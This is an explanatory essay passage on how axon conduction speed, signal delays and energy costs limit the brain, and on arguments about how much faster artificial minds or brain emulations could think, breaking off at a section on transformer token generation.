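The estimate of 5 milliseconds per neural step applies to cells that are close together. A signal to a distant part of the brain also has to travel along an axon, which can take several times as long as the step. The signal's speed depends on the axon's thickness and on whether the axon has an insulating layer called myelin.

### How a spike moves along an axon

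The inside of a resting axon is electrically negative compared with the outside. A spike begins when channels in the membrane open and let in positively charged sodium ions. Some of this current spreads along the inside of the axon and raises the voltage of the next patch of membrane. When that patch reaches its threshold, its own channels open, and so on down the axon. Each patch renews the spike, so it arrives at full strength however far it travels. Because the membrane stores charge, each patch takes time to reach its threshold.

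Thick axons conduct faster because current flows more easily through a wide tube and so reaches further ahead. In an axon without myelin, the distance it reaches is

λ = √(d × R_m / 4R_i)

where d is the diameter, R_m is the resistance of a unit area of membrane and R_i is the resistivity of the fluid inside. The time a patch takes to charge doesn't depend on the diameter, so the speed grows with the square root of d. Doubling the speed takes an axon four times as thick.

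Myelin is layers of fatty membrane that other cells wrap around the axon. It stops current from leaking out and reduces the charge that the axon's membrane has to store. The sodium channels cluster in short gaps between the wrapped stretches. Current passes quickly down each wrapped stretch, and only the gaps renew the spike, so it seems to jump from gap to gap. Thicker fibres have their gaps further apart, but each jump takes about the same time. Speed is therefore proportional to the fibre's diameter, including the myelin, at roughly 6 metres per second for each micrometre (thousandth of a millimetre).

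Myelin lets a much thinner axon conduct at the same speed. *Cortical dynamics in hand/forelimb S1 and M1 evoked by brief photostimulation*, a 2025 study of mice, gives a speed of about 0.2 metres per second for thin bare axons in the cortex. Speed in a bare axon rises with the square root of its width, so conducting 30 times as fast, at 6 metres per second, requires an axon 900 times as wide. If the original axon is 0.3 micrometres wide, the average that Lennie uses, the wider one would measure over a quarter of a millimetre. An axon with myelin needs to be only about one micrometre wide to reach that speed.

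### Typical speeds and record speeds

*Distribution of axon diameters in cortical white matter* (Liewald, Miller and colleagues, 2014) reports electron microscope measurements of axons from the brains of three people who had died in old age. White matter is the tissue beneath the cortex that contains its long-distance axons. The axons were between 0.16 and 9 micrometres wide, not counting their myelin sheaths. Most of the average widths were below 1 micrometre, and only a few axons were much thicker.

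*Short-range human cortico-cortical white matter fibers have thinner axons* (2025) found a median fibre width of 1.19 micrometres in the corpus callosum, the bundle that joins the two hemispheres, and 0.94 in short connections within the cortex. At 6 metres per second per micrometre, these fibres would conduct at about 7 and 5.6 metres per second. *White matter fiber bundles enable robust conduction and time-critical signaling* (2026) reconstructed 450,000 rat axons in three dimensions and found that variation in width along an axon has only a modest effect on speed, which suggests that it doesn't make such estimates unreliable.

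Signals travel fastest in the nerves of the body. *Purifying selection of the lysosomal enzymes arylsulfatase A and beta-galactocerebrosidase* gives speeds of 6 to 100 metres per second for myelinated human axons 2 to 20 micrometres wide. At 6 metres per second per micrometre of width, the thickest would reach 120 metres per second.

| Fibre | Speed (metres per second) |
|---|---|
| Thin bare axons in the mouse cortex | about 0.2 |
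| Bare fibres in the body's nerves | 0.5 to 2 |
| Short connections between neighbouring folds of the human cortex | 2 to 3 |
| Long connections within one human hemisphere | 3 to 6 |
| Typical human fibre between the hemispheres, estimated from its width | about 7 |
| Fastest axons recorded in the monkey cortex | 27 |
| Thickest fibres in the body's nerves | 100 to 120 |

Writers who compare brains with computers often quote a signal speed of 120 metres per second, which is about 20 times the speed of a typical long axon in the cortex. A touch on the hand reaches the cortex in about 20 milliseconds, according to the mouse study, averaging some 50 metres per second over a route of about a metre. A typical signal from one side of the brain to the other takes slightly longer, although it travels only about 15 centimetres.

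### Measurements in living people

The speeds in the table for connections within the human cortex come from van Blooijs, van den Boom and colleagues (2023), *Developmental trajectory of transmission speed in the human brain*. They studied 74 people aged 4 to 51 who had electrodes on the surface of the brain in preparation for epilepsy surgery. They sent brief electrical pulses through one pair of electrodes and timed the first peak in the response at other electrodes. To calculate speed, they divided the length of the nerve tract between the two places by this delay.

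Signals travelled along the brain's long connections at 1.5 to 3 metres per second in children and 3 to 6 in adults. Transmission delays kept shrinking until at least the age of 30, then levelled off at around 25 milliseconds.

In adults, signals took 20 to 30 milliseconds to travel the short connections, about the same as the long ones. Van Blooijs and colleagues suggest that this is because the short fibres are thinner. Another likely reason is that the receiving cells need time to build up a response after the signal arrives, so part of the delay isn't travel time. A signal that covers 10 centimetres in 25 milliseconds appears to travel at 4 metres per second, but if 10 of those milliseconds pass after it arrives, its real speed is 6.7 metres per second. Subtracting the response time matters more for short distances, and it would bring the measurements closer to the speeds implied by the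 fibres' width.

The method also misses the fastest signals. Electrical interference from the pulse hides the first 9 milliseconds, so over a distance of 10 centimetres the researchers could not have detected any signal faster than about 11 metres per second. *Intracranial Electrical Stimulation of the Superior Temporal Gyrus Evokes Rapid Responses* (2026) notes the further assumption that the first peak comes from signals travelling directly between the two places in the normal direction. The delay grows with distance in a way that partly supports this assumption.

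In *White matter conduction in the human brain is mostly slow*, Romero-Santiago, Yáñez-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured conduction speeds by combining electrical stimulation with brain scans that trace each tract's route. In four major bundles across 17 patients, they found mostly slow connections and a few very fast ones. They also calculated axon widths from these speeds, and the results were comparable with those from post-mortem studies, so there is now evidence from two quite different methods that fast axons are rare in the human brain.

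### How often the hemispheres can exchange signals

The time a signal takes to cross the brain limits how many times its two halves can respond to each other during a thought. The table is based on an assumed path of 15 centimetres, and its last column adds 5 milliseconds at each end for a cell to respond.

| Speed (metres per second) | One way (ms) | Round trip (ms) | Round trips in half a second, travel only | Round trips in half a second, with responses |
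|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 300 | 600 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 75 | 150 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 25 | 50 | 10 | 8 |
| 30 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 25 |
| 120 | 1.25 | 2.5 | 200 | 40 |

When signals travel along axons at a typical speed, the hemispheres can complete about eight exchanges in half a second. The hundred-step limit therefore overstates what the brain can do if many of the steps are between distant regions. Above 30 metres per second, the cells account for at least as much of the delay as the axons, and even if axons carried signals instantly, the hemispheres could complete only 50 exchanges in half a second.

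The actual delays cover nearly the whole range in the table. *The brain timewise* uses the widths of human callosal fibres to estimate that signals take between 3 and 300 milliseconds to cross between the hemispheres.

### Delay and the division of labour between hemispheres

Ringo and colleagues (1994), in *Time is of the essence*, proposed that these delays explain why the two hemispheres specialise. They calculated that an average fibre with myelin takes over 25 milliseconds to carry a signal between the temporal lobes. That delay might be tolerable once, but a network that has to settle on an answer, like the model of the Necker cube, needs many crossings. Ten rounds that take neighbouring cells 50 milliseconds would take 300 if the cells were in different hemispheres, because each round would last 30 milliseconds instead of 5. Gathering all the cells for the task in one hemisphere would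 be much quicker.

A few thick fibres carry signals between the hemispheres much faster, so Ringo and colleagues limit their claim to tasks that require sending more detail than these fibres can carry. They predict that animals with large brains, such as elephants and whales, will also have highly specialised hemispheres.

The evidence for this theory is mixed. *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity* found that primates with larger brains have longer communication paths and greater differences between the hemispheres, as the theory predicts. But *Corpus callosum microstructure in chimpanzees (pan troglodytes)* (2025) reports that a large comparison across mammals found only partial support. Brain size is clearly not the only influence, since *Hemispheric asymmetries and brain size in mammals* (2023) reports that relatively few common marmosets use both hands equally, although their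 brains are tiny.

*The architecture of functional lateralisation and its relationship to callosal connectivity* found that, in the human brain, functions concentrated on one side are associated with weaker connections between the hemispheres. That fits the idea that each side does its specialised work independently. It doesn't show that signal delay between the hemispheres caused functions to concentrate on one side, because a function that moved there for some other reason would also need those connections less.

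### Bostrom's ten milliseconds

In *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that slow axons limit how large a brain can be while still working as a single unit. He asks how large a system can be if a signal must be able to travel between any two parts and back in less than 10 milliseconds. The signal has 5 milliseconds for each direction, so the system's maximum width is the signal's speed multiplied by 0.005 seconds. A sphere of width w has a volume of πw³/6.

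| System | Speed (metres per second) | Greatest width | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain, at Bostrom's speed | 120 | 0.6 m | 0.11 m³ |
| Brain, at a typical cortical speed | 6 | 3 cm | 14 cm³ |
| Electronic system, at 70 per cent of the speed of light | 210 million | 1,050 km | 6 × 10¹⁷ m³ |

Bostrom compares the electronic system to a dwarf planet, with about 5 × 10¹⁸ times the volume of the brain in the first row. This is the source of his difference of eighteen orders of magnitude. The brain in the first row could have a volume of up to 110 litres, nearly 90 times the human brain's 1.3 litres or so. But if signals travel at 6 metres per second, the limit is smaller than a table-tennis ball, and a human brain is already about 90 times larger than that.

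The corrected speed widens the gap between brains and electronics to more than twenty-two orders of magnitude. It also casts doubt on the test, since human brains evidently work as single units with typical round trips of 50 milliseconds, which is above the test's arbitrary limit of 10 milliseconds.

A fairer test would measure the delay in each system's own steps. A round trip across the brain takes as long as 10 neural steps of 5 milliseconds. Bostrom's example of a modern processor, running at 2 gigahertz, completes 20 million cycles in 10 milliseconds. Relative to its own speed, a planet-sized computer would therefore wait far longer than a brain for signals from its other side. For a round trip to take only 10 cycles, or 5 nanoseconds, the computer could be no more than about half a metre across. It could probably tolerate longer delays, because one cycle accomplishes much less than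 one neural step. Still, a machine that uses electronic signals cannot be both planet-sized and as closely connected as a brain while running at full speed.

### Why the brain doesn't make every axon thick

Most axons are thin, even though thick ones carry signals much faster, mainly because thick axons take up more space. Doubling the speed of an axon with myelin means doubling its width, which quadruples its cross-section. A bare axon would need to be four times as wide, with sixteen times the cross-section.

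A larger brain also has longer distances to cover, which cancels much of the gain. Suppose every fibre in the white matter became twice as thick. White matter makes up 48 per cent of the human cerebrum, according to *Scaling Principles of White Matter Connectivity*. If the rest of the tissue stayed the same and the fibres lengthened in proportion to the cerebrum's width, the width would grow by a factor g, where

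g³ = 0.52 + 0.48 × 4 × g

Doubling the speed of signals would make the cerebrum about 1.5 times as large in each dimension, giving it 3.4 times its present volume. Signals would then have to travel 1.5 times as far, so delays would fall by only a quarter. In a brain made entirely of white matter, delays would not fall at all, because distances would double too. *The brain timewise* points out that a baby with such a large head could not be born.

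White matter takes up a larger share of bigger brains. Zhang and Sejnowski, in *A universal scaling law between gray matter and white matter*, found that its volume grows roughly as the 4/3 power of the volume of grey matter, which contains the cell bodies and local connections. Ten times as much grey matter therefore comes with about 22 times as much white matter. Liewald and colleagues cite a range from 6 per cent of the neocortex in hedgehogs to more than 40 per cent in humans.

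Large brains get round the problem by thickening only a few of their axons. *Functional Trade-Offs in White Matter Axonal Scaling* (Wang, Shultz and colleagues, 2008) compared the white matter of mammals from shrews to whales. Larger brains have a lower proportion of compact, slow axons without myelin and more thick, fast ones with it. If one axon in a thousand becomes ten times as thick, the brain gains a fast route for urgent signals and the bundle needs only about 10 per cent more space.

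This seems to be enough to keep the shortest delays nearly constant. *The brain timewise* reports that the fastest signals cross between the hemispheres in less than 5 milliseconds in all mammals, whatever their brain size. *Axonal structure-function relationships across experimental modalities* (2025) found similar crossing times in rats and people, although human hemispheres are much further apart. But electrical recordings tend to pick up the thickest axons, so these results provide little information about the slower majority.

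### The energy cost of a spike

Energy is the other constraint. After a spike, pumps in the membrane must remove the sodium that entered, and they run on ATP, the molecule cells use as fuel. In a bare axon, the energy needed per spike is proportional to the membrane's surface area, so doubling the speed by making the axon four times as thick would also quadruple the energy needed.

Attwell and Laughlin (2001) estimated in detail how much energy neurons in the rat cortex use to send signals. Lennie adapted their method to human neurons, which have longer branches and more synapses, and found that a spike uses 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, 3.3 times as many as in a rat.

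| Part of the cost of a spike | Share |
|---|---|
| Voltage changes in the receiving cells | 52% |
| Sending the spike along the axon | 33% |
| Spread of the spike into the dendrites and cell body | about 6% |
| Releasing the chemical transmitter | 5% |
| Recycling the transmitter | 4% |

This cost underlies his estimate of 0.16 spikes per second for the average neuron. The cortex uses about 3.4 × 10²¹ molecules of ATP per minute, and half of this powers the pumps. Most of the pumps' share goes on keeping cells at their resting voltage, which leaves 3.9 × 10²⁰ molecules per minute for spikes. The pumps bear 2.2 billion of the 2.4 billion molecules that each spike costs, so the average rate is

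3.9 × 10²⁰ / (60 seconds × 1.9 × 10¹⁰ neurons × 2.2 × 10⁹) ≈ 0.16 spikes per second

A brain with a much higher average firing rate would need far more food. Lennie estimates that an average of 1.8 spikes per second would make the cortex use more energy than the whole brain normally does, and that an average of 13 would make it use more than the whole body does. At 100 spikes per second, which a single neuron can briefly reach, the cortex would need 79 times its normal energy supply. The brain already accounts for about 20 per cent of an adult's energy use and closer to 50 per cent of a child's.

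The exact rate is uncertain because the energy available for spikes is the small difference between two large numbers. If the cortex used 10 per cent more energy at rest, a third less would be left for spikes. Lennie writes that no single source of error has a large effect, but his supplement gives a rate of only 0.02 if the pumps use 40 per cent of the cortex's energy instead of 50, and 0.30 if they use 60. The energy needed to send a spike along the axon matters less, since removing it entirely would raise the average rate only to about 0.24.

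As a separate check, brain scans show that the visual cortex uses about 50 per cent more glucose when people look at a rich, flickering display than when they sit in the dark. Lennie calculates that this increase would let between one neuron in 63 and one in 25 fire at 50 spikes per second, and he considers the lower proportion more likely. Few neurons can therefore be strongly active at once, even in the visual cortex, which is among the areas that use the most energy.

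### Sending signals and processing them

*Communication consumes 35 times more energy than computation in the human cortex* (Levy and Calvert, 2021) divides the energy budget differently, counting a neuron's summing of its inputs as computation, and spikes and transmitter release as communication. Levy and Calvert's preprint, *Cerebral cortical communication overshadows computational energy-use*, estimates that the cortex uses 0.1 watts for computation and 3.5 watts for long-distance communication. The whole brain takes in about 20 watts of glucose, so the familiar comparison between a 20-watt brain and a high-power computer greatly overstates the power the cortex uses for computation by this definition.

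The ratio of 35 depends heavily on how energy use is counted. An earlier draft of the analysis put computation at 0.2 watts and the ratio at just over 20. In Lennie's budget, the voltage changes in receiving cells use more energy than sending spikes along axons, which is hard to reconcile with either ratio. But Levy and Calvert's theory has passed a test that doesn't apply to a simple energy budget. They calculated that a neuron would use energy most efficiently if it took about 2,000 successful synaptic signals to make it fire, and a separate estimate from data gave about 2,500.

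Levy and Calvert estimate that even for computation, a neuron uses about a hundred million times as much energy per bit as the most efficient device physics allows. The brain uses little energy compared with today's computers, but its energy needs come from the way cells work, and other hardware need not share them.

Scarce energy does not explain why people make deliberate decisions one at a time. Even one active neuron in 312 amounts to about 60 million neurons, enough for 30,000 of the 2,000-neuron decision circuits that Zheng and Meister describe. Lennie says that scarce spikes do not limit people to one or a few tasks at a time. He does suggest that scarce energy helps to explain attention, because the brain has to direct its limited supply to the areas that need it most. If 3 per cent of the neurons in an active area fired strongly, less than a tenth of the cortex could be active.

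## The argument from slow neurons to fast artificial minds

Slow cells, slow axons and scarce energy limit the brain. Electronic hardware has different limits, so some writers conclude that an artificial mind could think far faster than a person.

1. A neuron fires at most a few hundred times per second, while a transistor (the tiny electronic switch that processors consist of) can switch billions of times per second.
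2. Spikes travel at 120 metres per second or less, while signals in machines travel at close to the speed of light.
3. A machine can do the work of one neural step in so few operations that most of its advantage remains.
4. So a machine could do the same thinking thousands to millions of times faster.

The figures for switches and signals are broadly right, and most of the disagreement is about how much work a neural step involves. The argument also depends on a usually unstated assumption that the machine has enough hardware to do everything the brain does in parallel, at the faster pace.

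### From ten million to ten thousand

In the passage from *Superintelligence* that AI Impacts reproduces, Bostrom puts the peak speed of a neuron at about 200 hertz and that of a microprocessor at about 2 gigahertz:

2,000,000,000 / 200 = 10,000,000

He compares only components and does not claim that a machine would think ten million times faster. He infers that anything a brain does in under a second can use little more than a hundred sequential operations, "perhaps only a few dozen", and notes that many important algorithms are hard to run in parallel. He thinks a mind that added fast sequential processing to the brain's skill with patterns could do many tasks far more efficiently.

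Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of advanced AI since the early 2000s, argued for a millionfold speedup over human thought. At that speed, a year of human thinking would take 32 seconds. According to Erdil (2024), in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, Yudkowsky compared 1-gigahertz processors with brains running at 1 to 100 hertz in a 2010 debate with the economist Robin Hanson. The processors are ten million to a billion times faster by that comparison, so a millionfold speedup would leave the machine at least ten clock cycles for each neural spike.

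Yudkowsky has since become more cautious. In *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Nate Soares allow a thousand transistor operations for each spike, and take the fastest neurons to fire 100 times per second:

1,000,000,000 / (100 × 1,000) = 10,000

Some human neurons can fire more than 300 times per second, which would cut the result to about 3,000. But firing rates are the wrong divisor, because they don't measure how quickly a neuron can respond. By Lennie's estimate, the average cortical neuron fires about once every six seconds, and dividing 2 gigahertz by that rate would make the machine more than ten billion times faster. Yet that neuron can still respond within milliseconds when its input arrives. At 5 milliseconds per neural step, the brain takes 200 steps per second. That matches Bostrom's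 number, so his ratio stands, but the ratio from Yudkowsky and Soares falls to 5,000.

### Clock ticks and useful work

A processor's circuits work in time with its clock, but they do very little in a single tick. Erdil gives the example of Nvidia's A100, a chip that many companies have used to run AI models. Its clock ticks 1.41 billion times per second, but fetching a number from even the nearest memory takes about 30 ticks. The table compares his figures with a neural step of 5 milliseconds.

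| Event on the chip | Time | How many times shorter than a neural step |
|---|---|---|
| One clock tick | 0.7 nanoseconds | 7 million |
| Access to the nearest memory | 21 nanoseconds | 240,000 |
| Access to the next level of memory | 140 to 250 nanoseconds | 20,000 to 35,000 |
| Any matrix multiplication at all | 4.5 microseconds | 1,100 |
| A matrix multiplication that keeps the chip busy | 100 microseconds | 50 |

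A matrix multiplication computes the weighted sums for a whole layer of artificial neurons, so it is the chip's closest equivalent to one neural step. By that comparison, the A100 is 50 to 1,100 times faster per step, rather than seven million times. Erdil concludes that inferring how fast an AI thinks from its chip's clock speed is "a sloppy argument".

His figures describe one chip, designed more for total work per second than for the speed of each result, so they are not limits of electronics. An engineer who works on AI chips replied that a machine could have a separate multiplier for every connection in a network, so that no multiplier has to wait for another or for data. Nvidia's later H100 has about 560,000 multipliers by his count, so a model with 175 billion connections would need about 310,000 times as much silicon. He calculates that such a machine could run a million or more times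 faster than the brain, but he doesn't expect anyone to build it, because sharing the same silicon among many users would make more money.

### How much happens in one neural step

The thousand operations that Yudkowsky and Soares allow are sequential, and each can involve any number of transistors. They imagine hundreds of transistors that represent the strength of a neuron's spike and change state a thousand times as the spike travels. They leave out the computation that determines whether the neuron fires, saying only that they would be surprised if it took well over a thousand switches in series. But that computation is most of what a neuron does, so it is worth estimating.

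A simple model neuron multiplies each input by the strength of its synapse, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. With 17,500 inputs, dedicated circuits could do all the multiplications at once and the additions in 15 rounds. Including the comparison, that makes 17 steps in sequence. If each step takes eight clock ticks, the decision takes 136 ticks, well within the allowance.

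Imitating a real neuron takes more computation. Beniaguev and his colleagues needed a seven-layer network to imitate a pyramidal cell. If each layer took 136 ticks, one run of the network would take 952. The network has to run once for every millisecond of brain time, not just once per spike. At a billion ticks per second, each run would take just under a microsecond, so the network would be about a thousand times faster than the cell.

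This complexity adds much more to the amount of computation than to the number of steps. The network contains millions of adjustable numbers. If each of the cortex's 19 billion neurons needed only one million, and each number were used once per millisecond, a real-time simulation would take about 2 × 10¹⁹ multiplications per second. Counting one operation for each spike that arrives at a synapse gives 5 × 10¹³ operations per second, about 400,000 times fewer.

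Much of the online debate after the book's publication came from confusing the amount of work with the delay. Critics called the thousand operations absurdly low, since a neuron has thousands of synapses and even one multiplication takes thousands of transistors. Defenders answered that most of this work can happen at the same time, and at least one critic withdrew his objection. Both sides are right, because a fast artificial brain has to do as much work as the critics describe within the delay the defenders describe.

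One calculation from the debate overestimates a chip's delay by counting too many multiplications. It treats an update of 7,000 neurons, all connected to one another, as a multiplication of two matrices with 7,000 rows and columns. That takes an H100 about a millisecond, which would make the chip only ten times faster than a neuron firing 100 times per second. But the neurons' activity at any moment is a single column of 7,000 numbers, so updating it takes 49 million multiplications, not 343 billion. The arithmetic would take a tenth of a microsecond at the chip's full speed, and most of the delay would come from starting the calculation and fetching the numbers.

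### Operations per second

Running a brain's worth of computation N times faster takes N times as many operations per second. The best-known estimate of the rate needed to match a brain at normal speed is in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020). Carlsmith wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, after consulting more than 30 experts. He counts floating-point operations, such as single additions or multiplications.

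The method Carlsmith trusts most is to model the brain's mechanisms in just enough detail to reproduce what it does. He allows about 1 to 100 operations for each spike that arrives at a synapse. The cortex has 50 trillion such arrivals per second, so modelling it would take 5 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second. His range for the whole brain is wider, from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷, because the number of synapses and their average activity are uncertain. He thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ is enough to match what the brain does, and gives less than a 10 per cent chance that more than 10²¹ is needed.

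Another method starts from a part of the brain that engineers can already imitate and scales up. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec treated the retina as a million fibres, each signalling ten times per second about an edge or a movement that takes 100 calculations to detect. That makes a billion calculations per second. Neural networks that predict the spikes of ganglion cells need far more, 10¹³ or 10¹⁴ operations per second when scaled to the whole retina. The resulting estimates for the whole brain range from 10¹² to 10²⁰ operations per second, depending on the retinal model and on whether the scaling goes by mass, neurons, synapses or energy. Carlsmith gives these results less weight, partly because the retina is so unlike the rest of the brain.

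The table applies his figures to the H100, which performs about 10¹⁵ operations per second and draws 700 watts. The H100 is no longer the newest AI chip. With a chip ten times as fast, the table's chip counts would be a tenth as large.

| Operations per second to match a brain | H100s needed for human speed | Speedup with 1,000 H100s | H100s needed for a millionfold speedup | Power for a millionfold speedup |
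|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹³ | one hundredth of one | 100,000 | 10,000 | 7 megawatts |
| 10¹⁵ | 1 | 1,000 | 1 million | 700 megawatts |
| 10¹⁷ | 100 | 10 | 100 million | 70 gigawatts |
| 10²¹ | 1 million | 0.001 | 1 trillion | 700 terawatts |

The same thousand chips could run a mind ten times faster than a person or 100,000 times faster, and both speeds are within the range Carlsmith finds plausible. Uncertainty about the brain therefore matters more here than the choice of chip. Carlsmith's figures also assume the right software, which he says may be very hard to create.

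Even these speedups are maximums, because they assume that the chips can divide the work perfectly. Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, applies Amdahl's law, which gives the speedup from using n processors instead of one:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/n)

Here f is the fraction of the work that can run in parallel. If f is 99.9 per cent, a thousand chips are only 500 times faster than one, and a million chips are still slightly less than 1,000 times faster. Sotala suggests that extra parallel hardware might give a digital mind little extra speed but let it consider more things at once, much as if it had a larger working memory.

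### Memory, distance and heat

Carlsmith warns that operations per second are often not the bottleneck, because a processor sits idle while it waits for data. He mentions a brain simulation by the neuroscientist Eugene Izhikevich, who lacked the 10,000 terabytes of memory needed to store all the synaptic strengths, so the program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

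A faster mind has the same synapses, so it needs no more storage, but it has to read them more often. If each spike that arrives at a synapse requires one byte from memory, a simulated cortex must read 50 terabytes per second at human speed and 50,000 at a thousand times that speed. The brain avoids moving most of this data because its synapses both store memories and process signals.

Distance becomes a problem at high speeds. A typical signal takes about 25 milliseconds to cross between the brain's hemispheres. In a machine running a thousand times faster, the equivalent delay is 25 microseconds. Light in an optical fibre travels about 5 kilometres in that time, which is easily enough to span a data centre. At a million times human speed, the machine could be no more than about 5 metres wide if its delays were to stay in proportion to the brain's, and a million H100s with their cooling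 equipment would not fit in that space.

Erdil made a similar objection to the engineer's proposal for a multiplier at every connection. A brain-sized network with 10¹⁵ connections would cover about two square kilometres of silicon, and a single clock signal could not cross it more than about 300,000 times per second. The engineer answered that each chip can run on its own, faster clock. This would speed up connections within a chip, but a signal would take just as long to reach the far side of the machine.

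One reply to Erdil treats heat as an advantage for machines. By its rough figures, a high-end processor gives off about 1,000 watts per cubic centimetre and the brain about 0.01. If silicon could run the brain's computations, it could use 100,000 times as much power in the same space, and designers usually turn extra power into speed. But it would be 100,000 times as fast only if it used the same energy per operation as the brain. If the brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second on 20 watts, it gets 35 times as many operations from each joule as an H100 does. That reduces the speed advantage to about 3,000 times, and even this assumes that a solid block of silicon could be kept cool in the middle. If the brain does only 10¹³ operations per second, the H100 is already about three times as efficient.

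Future chips may use far less energy, since Levy and Calvert estimate that neurons use a hundred million times the physical minimum for computation. But fast machines cannot reach such a minimum. *Brain Efficiency*, an online analysis, points out that the simplest formula for the energy needed to erase a bit applies only if the operation is infinitely slow or no more reliable than a coin toss.

### Physical limits, emulated brains and other kinds of AI

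The speedup argument can support three claims: that physics permits very fast minds, that a copy of a human brain could run fast, and that an AI with a different design will think fast. The evidence is much better for the claim about physics than for the other two.

The brain is slow because it relies on leaky membranes and salty water, a limitation that other materials do not share. Sandberg, in *There is plenty of time at the bottom*, reports that electronic and optical devices can switch in about a picosecond, a trillionth of a second. Molecules would start to break apart at about 10¹⁵ changes per second, so he puts today's computers about five orders of magnitude below the limit for ordinary matter. At that limit, each change would take a femtosecond, in which light travels only 300 nanometres, so nothing large could run that fast as a single unit.

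Yudkowsky's millionfold speedup is much less extreme. In a machine the size of a brain, signals would have to travel a million times faster than in the fastest nerve fibres, or 120 million metres per second, which is below the speed of light in glass. The energy requirement is harder to meet. If thinking at human speed takes 10¹⁵ operations per second, the machine would need chips about 500 times as efficient as the H100 to produce no more heat per cubic centimetre than a processor does now. Known physics does not rule out such efficiency, but it is far beyond that of the hardware in the table.

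An emulation would be a program that copies a particular brain closely enough to reproduce its thinking. It would go through the same steps as the original, so running it faster would speed up every kind of thought by the same factor. This is the only one of the three cases in which "a thousand times faster" has a single clear meaning. *Sentience and clock speed* (Tomasik, 2011) quotes an example from Bostrom and Yudkowsky in which an emulation running a thousand times faster than a brain sees the outside world slow down a thousandfold. A cup that takes half a second to fall would seem to take more than eight minutes.

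Copying all the relevant biology may take a lot of computing power. Sotala cites a 2008 estimate by Sandberg and Bostrom that an emulation running at human speed would most likely need 10¹⁸ to 10²⁵ operations per second. One emulated person would therefore need between a thousand and ten billion H100s, and running the emulation a thousand times faster would take at least a million. Carlsmith's figures are lower because he estimates how much computing power would be enough to match the brain's performance by any method.

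In Hanson's account, an emulation's speed depends on hardware prices rather than the brain's limits, because its owner pays for speed. According to AI Impacts' *Time flies when robots rule the earth*, he reasons that an emulation running twice as fast needs about twice as much computing power but the same amount of memory. Slowing it down saves money until memory becomes the main cost. Some emulations could therefore live whole lifetimes while others were starting a single thought.

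The argument is least informative about AI systems that do not copy the brain. Such a system might need much less computation than an emulation, and Sotala lists estimates as low as 10¹¹ operations per second. But the number of steps it takes to reach a judgement depends on its own design. According to Erdil, a language model with 100 layers needs about 200 matrix multiplications in a row for each forward pass. At 100 microseconds each, that takes 20 milliseconds. If every connection had its own multiplier, a matrix multiplication with 10,000 inputs would take about 15 operations in sequence. At eight clock ticks per operation and a billion ticks per second, that is 120 nanoseconds. The whole pass would then take 24 microseconds plus the time for signals to travel through the wires, making it up to 800 times faster.

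None of those numbers depends on how fast neurons fire. We also can't work out from them how many forward passes the model needs to match a thought that takes a person half a second or a minute. The brain's limits show that human speed is not a natural maximum, but we can't use them to predict how much faster or slower than a human a particular AI will be.

Some people who reject the clock comparison still expect fast AI for other reasons. One participant in the discussion of Erdil's article agrees that dividing gigahertz by hertz is the wrong calculation, but is fairly confident that future systems will think and act 10 to 100 times faster than people once engineers have had time to improve them. Erdil accepts that AI may do many tasks that much faster, but he expects the gains to come from better software and more total computation rather than from shorter delays.

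### Speed without better methods

*Superintelligence 5*, part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, summarises the three forms of superintelligence that the book distinguishes. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does but faster, a collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds working together, and a quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people cannot do at all. Sceptics doubt that speed alone achieves much.

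Chess shows why they might be right. If a program examines every possible line of play and each position allows 30 moves, looking one move further ahead takes 30 times as much work. A millionfold speedup lets the program look only four moves further, counting each player's moves separately, because 30⁴ is 810,000. Strong human players examine far fewer positions but choose them well. A commenter on Erdil's article recalls that people long kept their advantage over computers in games by post, where both sides had plenty of time, because their way of searching made better use of that time.

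Better algorithms can speed up computation more than faster hardware does. Sotala cites a benchmark production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000.

Erdil adds that speed and quality often conflict. A program can produce random words almost instantly, while larger language models write better text but take longer per word. He argues that GPT-4 was in a useful sense a faster thinker than the smaller GPT-3.5 on hard tasks, although it produced words more slowly. Words per second is a poor measure of thinking speed, just as a calculator's quick output doesn't make it a faster thinker than either model.

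A good reply to this is that a machine with fast steps can succeed with a worse method that takes more of them. Another commenter compares a bicycle with a motorcycle, which has more parts and wastes more energy but still arrives first. The reply works when the number of extra steps is limited, but not for methods like exhaustive chess search, in which the work multiplies with every move.

Others point to the history of science. A commenter in the reading group counted significant discoveries on four lists and found that the number per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000. He concluded that adding more scientists now achieves almost nothing. Others replied that earlier scientists had already made the easy discoveries. One who had worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, said each publishable experiment had been much harder than the one before. The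 count is weak evidence because a list of great discoveries may include only a limited number from each period.

It also concerns the number of thinkers rather than their speed. According to the reading group's introduction, a person working ten times as fast would find a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching separately would find it only slightly sooner. The difference is greatest when each step depends on the last, as in repeatedly squaring a 100-digit number. A thousand helpers would barely shorten that calculation, but someone working a thousand times as fast would finish it in a thousandth of the time.

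## How fast AI systems run now

We can measure the speed of AI systems already in use instead of relying only on theory. Language models are the easiest to time. They read and write text in tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word. Leading models write about 50 to 150 tokens per second, and special hardware raises this to 750. People speak at about 3.5 tokens per second. These rates alone don't show how much faster a model is than a person at answering a question, because the model may write thousands of tokens before it gives an answer.

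### One token at a time

Almost all language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each transform the output of the layer below. In a forward pass, the text so far enters at the bottom, and the top layer produces a probability for every possible next token. The system picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a model conventionally makes 1,000 forward passes in a row to write 1,000 tokens.

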